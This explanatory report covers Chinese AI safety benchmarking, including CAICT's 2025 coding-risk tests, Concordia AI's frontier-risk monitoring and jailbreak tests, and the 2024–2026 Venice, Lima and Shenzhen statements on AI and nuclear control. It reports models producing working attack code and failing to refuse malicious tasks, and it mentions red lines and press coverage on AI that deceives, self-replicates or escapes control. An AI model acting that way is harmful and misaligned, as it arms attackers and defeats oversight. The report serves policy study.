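Developers release new models every few weeks, so a benchmark loses much of its value if nobody runs it again. In mid-2025 Ding checked three well-known Chinese safety benchmarks and reported in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* that two were no longer being updated. The testing group SuperCLUE had last added models to its safety benchmark in January 2024. The ranking for Flames, a test of models' values from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan, still showed results from December 2023.

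Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh. Developers could run the tests on their own, and in December 2024 SuperCLUE had released a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The benchmark includes prompts that test resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards.

Ding called CAICT, which released new results every quarter, "the clear standout". But he thought the scope of its benchmark was shrinking, because the update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. The topics in the first round had included "Inclination for anti-humanity". Hallucination was still a real problem, since all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time in CAICT results that Ding later reproduced in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT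 2025)*.

In March 2026 he withdrew the claim about shrinking scope because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of models that write code. His finding about the other two benchmarks still stood. He may have conceded too much about CAICT, since some weeks later Concordia AI still described its published results for 2025 as narrower than its 2024 framework because they covered only hallucination and code. CAICT had dropped several topics but had tested code, an important one, in much more depth.

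### The coding tests of 2025

In July 2025 CAICT tested fifteen open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The tests covered accidents, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as requests for malware. CAICT rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

According to Concordia AI, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real damage without any changes. The models refused more advanced attack prompts less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

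These are the most informative results CAICT has published on a frontier risk. They measure something close to the harm itself, and they reflect poorly on three leading Chinese developers, all of which had signed the AIIA commitments seven months earlier. They do not show that anyone could use the code against a well-defended target, because such an attack takes more than one working program.

CAICT named the three companies, but the totals show little about how each company's models scored. Only four models did better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. DeepSeek's two models could both have been low risk or both high risk, and Zhipu's four could all have been better than medium or all medium or worse.

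CAICT also reported that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose 200% when testers tried to induce it. It named neither the model nor the company, so users cannot tell whether the finding applies to the model they use. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1, which it tested with Ant Group. According to ChinAI, they found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and they called this a new type of content security risk. They treated the model's reasoning, which safety researchers value being able to read, as more text to check against the content rules.

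### Testing in 2026

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Benchmark, its most thorough revision so far. A new section on frontier safety covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Other new sections deal with agents and particular industries, such as energy and finance.

In CAICT's results for the first quarter of 2026, agents that run on users' own devices rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks. One would expect this pattern from developers who had prepared for content tests. Concordia AI noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new framework and that it was unclear when CAICT would test for the frontier risks.

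In March CAICT invited companies to register for a further round, with tests in June and July. The round included tests of coding models, AI smartphones and how autonomously AI can write code. CAICT promised to publicise the results and issue certificates, so the design now gave companies a commercial reason to take part.

Opinions differ on how much had changed by then. In the Asia Society's report on the July 2026 conference, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that Chinese regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and content, and that loss of control was largely absent from companies' priorities. In the same report, Triolo saw a maturing network of specialists, with those in Shanghai building the technical means of testing and those in Beijing working out which risks to test for. Graylin was describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was describing research institutes,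 so both can be right, but regulators' priorities matter more to a company about to release a model.

The most regular public testing for frontier risks came from outside the state. In late 2025 Concordia AI launched a platform that monitors models from leading Chinese and foreign developers for risks of cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. It gives each model a risk index in each area and names the developers, which CAICT mostly does not do.

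According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest risk index for any model rose over the previous year by 31% for cyber attacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. The cyber attack indices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early and then fell, which suggests that Chinese developers can reduce a risk when they work on it.

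Later reports were less encouraging about loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety from loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the increase may come from changes in the tests, since Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform only weeks before.

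## International statements: the Venice dialogue and the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

In 2024 Chinese developers could release a model without testing it for frontier risks. That September, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice proposed that governments stop allowing this. In November the presidents of China and the United States agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a much narrower measure than the scientists had proposed.

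### Who met in Venice

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West outside government channels. Five scientists convened the third meeting, held from 5 to 8 September 2024: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Berggruen Institute. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the Tsinghua University professor Xue Lan was among the governance experts who helped develop the proposals.

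Concordia AI listed participants and signatories from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu, whose chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed. Others came from Anthropic, Singapore's AI safety institute and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. A scientist's signature does not commit their employer or the Chinese government. Zhipu had already signed the Seoul commitments in May, so the meeting probably attracted people who already took frontier risks seriously.

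### The three proposals

In Beijing that March, IDAIS had set five red lines for AI: copying itself without human help, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyber attacks and deceiving people. In Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement and made three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

The Venice statement called for states to make emergency preparedness agreements. Each state would have an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. States would agree on minimum measures, including model registration, incident reports and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response. They could enforce these measures by letting only compliant developers into their markets. China already had a registration test for models, though it dealt mainly with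 content.

Under the proposed safety assurance framework, developers would have to show their national authorities that a model would not cross a red line. A model below an "early-warning threshold" of capability would need only limited testing. For a model above the threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case, an argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Independent audits and monitoring after release would follow.

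This is much stricter than either set of company commitments, because outsiders would judge whether a company's safeguards worked. It may also have been impossible to satisfy. The scientists wrote that testing gives only a rough understanding of a model and that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. A strict regulator would therefore have had to stop development of the most capable models until that science existed.

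The remaining proposal was for global funds for independent research on safety and verification. Verification means checking that a developer or another state is telling the truth, ideally without seeing its secrets. The scientists suggested audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

Published copies of the statement differ on the size of the funds. In the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the funds would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a version with a target of one third. The AGORA wording is vaguer, and a government could claim to meet it with almost any sum.

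### Reactions to Venice

Gardels, who edits *Noema*, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the meeting, gave one of the warmest responses. He compared IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards and helped lay the groundwork for several treaties. Futurism, an American technology site, described the statement as "a call to arms" and highlighted its warning of catastrophe.

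The best-documented Chinese reaction came from the experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory who cited the statement in their commentary on the TC260 framework, though they were not speaking for the government. Concordia AI covered the Venice meeting in its newsletter and its review of 2024 but mentioned no official Chinese response, so if there was one, it cannot have been prominent.

The dates give little support to the idea that the Venice statement led to later Chinese measures, although those measures resemble parts of it. TC260 published its framework the day after the meeting ended, too soon to have drawn on the statement, and the Party had already called for AI oversight systems in July. CnAISDA followed five months after the meeting and included Shanghai AI Laboratory. Ideas from Venice may have reached CnAISDA through the laboratory, but the laboratory's involvement in both is not evidence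 that they did.

On 26 September, 21 experts led by Bengio and the American policy scholar Alondra Nelson signed a second statement, the Manhattan Declaration on scientific cooperation over AI. The three Chinese signatories were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba Cloud's founder Wang Jian and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse. Zeng had also signed the Venice statement.

Within China, the *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, gave a page to three expert essays on AI oversight in November. According to Concordia AI's summary, one essay warned that AI agents might manipulate users' emotions, cause problems in the physical world and interact unpredictably, as in a stock market "flash crash". The state news agency Xinhua had gone further in July with an article on agents that deceive people and escape their control. The essays are not Party policy, but the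 newspaper's editors are unlikely to have given a page to a subject that the leadership considered off limits.

### One pledge in three accounts

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They issued no joint document. The White House (2024) published one account, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two: a formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and a fuller account from its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

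| Subject | White House | Chinese spokesperson | Formal Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Identical | "stressed" instead of "affirmed", otherwise identical |
| AI risks | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" | No mention |
| Military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" | No mention |
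| Place of the nuclear pledge | Middle of the AI paragraph | Middle of the AI paragraph | End of the AI paragraph |

The pledge does not mention AI in any of the three accounts, though in the Chinese spokesperson's version the same sentence goes on to discuss military AI. The connection with AI comes from the surrounding text and from Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who told reporters that the pledge concerned "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". News organisations made the link explicit, as in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). That is a fair reading of the context, but taken literally, the pledge would also rule out a launch system that fired automatically without using AI.

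An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the formal Chinese readout put the nuclear line in the final sentence of its main body, and suggested that this might reflect China's reluctance, since the United States had reportedly been pushing for such an agreement. The spokesperson's account weakens that argument. China published it within hours of the readout, and it matches the American text almost phrase for phrase, including the parts on AI risks and military AI.

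### How the two governments got there

Biden and Xi had agreed to work on AI safety and risk at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia AI thought these talks might have covered catastrophic misuse and loss of control, because the director of the US AI Safety Institute took part. The two countries also co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations that year. When Sullivan visited Beijing in August, he and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time".

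In September, however, China declined to endorse a non-binding document on military AI at a summit in Seoul, separate from the May summit where companies signed their safety commitments. The document included a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

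In Lima a reporter asked Sullivan whether China's position had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he replied. "We had this agreement today." He would not explain China's reasoning. China may never have objected to the principle, only to the Seoul document. That document's phrase "all actions" covers more than the final decision, and the document also dealt with other military uses of AI. China's premier, Li Qiang, had called human control over AI a red line in January 2024, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

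### What the statement leaves out

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that detect an attack, assess it or recommend a response. Neither government defined "human control".

If an AI system wrongly identified a missile launch and a second system recommended targets, a president with a few minutes to decide could accept both without breaking the pledge, because a human would have made the decision. The pledge would also permit a commander to rely on a machine's advice every time. It might even permit a leader to approve in advance a system that launches by itself under certain conditions, depending on what counts as control.

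The Biden–Xi statement also provides no means of verification. Neither country agreed to inspections or exchanges of information about its command systems, so each has to rely on the other's assurances. The Venice scientists wanted their research funds to solve this problem.

Some of these gaps would be hard to close. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. He proposes instead that China and the United States agree on red lines and detailed methods for assessing risk, according to Concordia AI's summary of his views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would also bring in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia.

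### Was it worth having?

According to the White House transcript of his briefing, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He argued that the longer-term risk was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas, and that it made sense to start with a straightforward principle and build on it. He distinguished this work, which aims to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which limits the number and location of weapons. He had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would continue the work.

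In defending the statement, he concedes much of the sceptics' case. If neither country intended to automate a launch, neither gave anything up, and the agreement's value depended on what followed. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still called the statement helpful because it reduced concern that major powers might automate launch decisions. Officials in each country can also cite a public promise against a colleague who proposes doing so.

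Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is more sceptical about talks with China in general. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls, which he thinks is the only way to change China's calculations. The Lima statement is weak evidence against him. China agreed to it while American chip controls were in force, but it required little of China and nobody could check compliance.

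### From Lima to the 2026 summits

The second round of talks did not take place under Biden, and Concordia AI describes a two-year freeze after the Geneva meeting. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control called for keeping weapon systems under human control. According to Concordia AI, its section on nuclear weapons did not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the omission because Chinese government bodies had raised such risks elsewhere.

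The freeze began to end after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the two countries would start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a different problem from nuclear command. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* listed AI among the important issues that received only "a light touch" at the summit.

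Chinese scholars made more specific proposals. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, warned that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and wanted the two governments to have a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also proposed incident reporting, along with red lines for AI in nuclear command. She added that China would not accept rules that the United States had defined alone.

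When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement was close to the incident proposals. It was also the kind of practical step Sullivan had hoped would follow Lima, though it came after a long gap and under a different administration. It is unclear whether the leaders also renewed the nuclear pledge during the visit.

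Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His remarks did not mention nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and does not mention military decisions.

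Neither account of Shenzhen repeats the Lima pledge. Bessent's version would include it by implication, since a nuclear strike is a major military action, and it also extends to conventional weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because a person who only passes on a machine's order is involved. The evidence for the 2026 agreement on military decisions is also weaker, because it rests on an American official's television interview, whereas both governments published the same pledge in 2024. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

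Separately, Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, made a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the main subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, and does not include AI among them.

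China and the United States could use the promised dialogue to discuss AI in early warning and command, and it would include Russia, as Sun had suggested. But China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. Daryl Kimball, head of the US-based Arms Control Association, welcomed the reaffirmation but said, "We need much more than rhetoric" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
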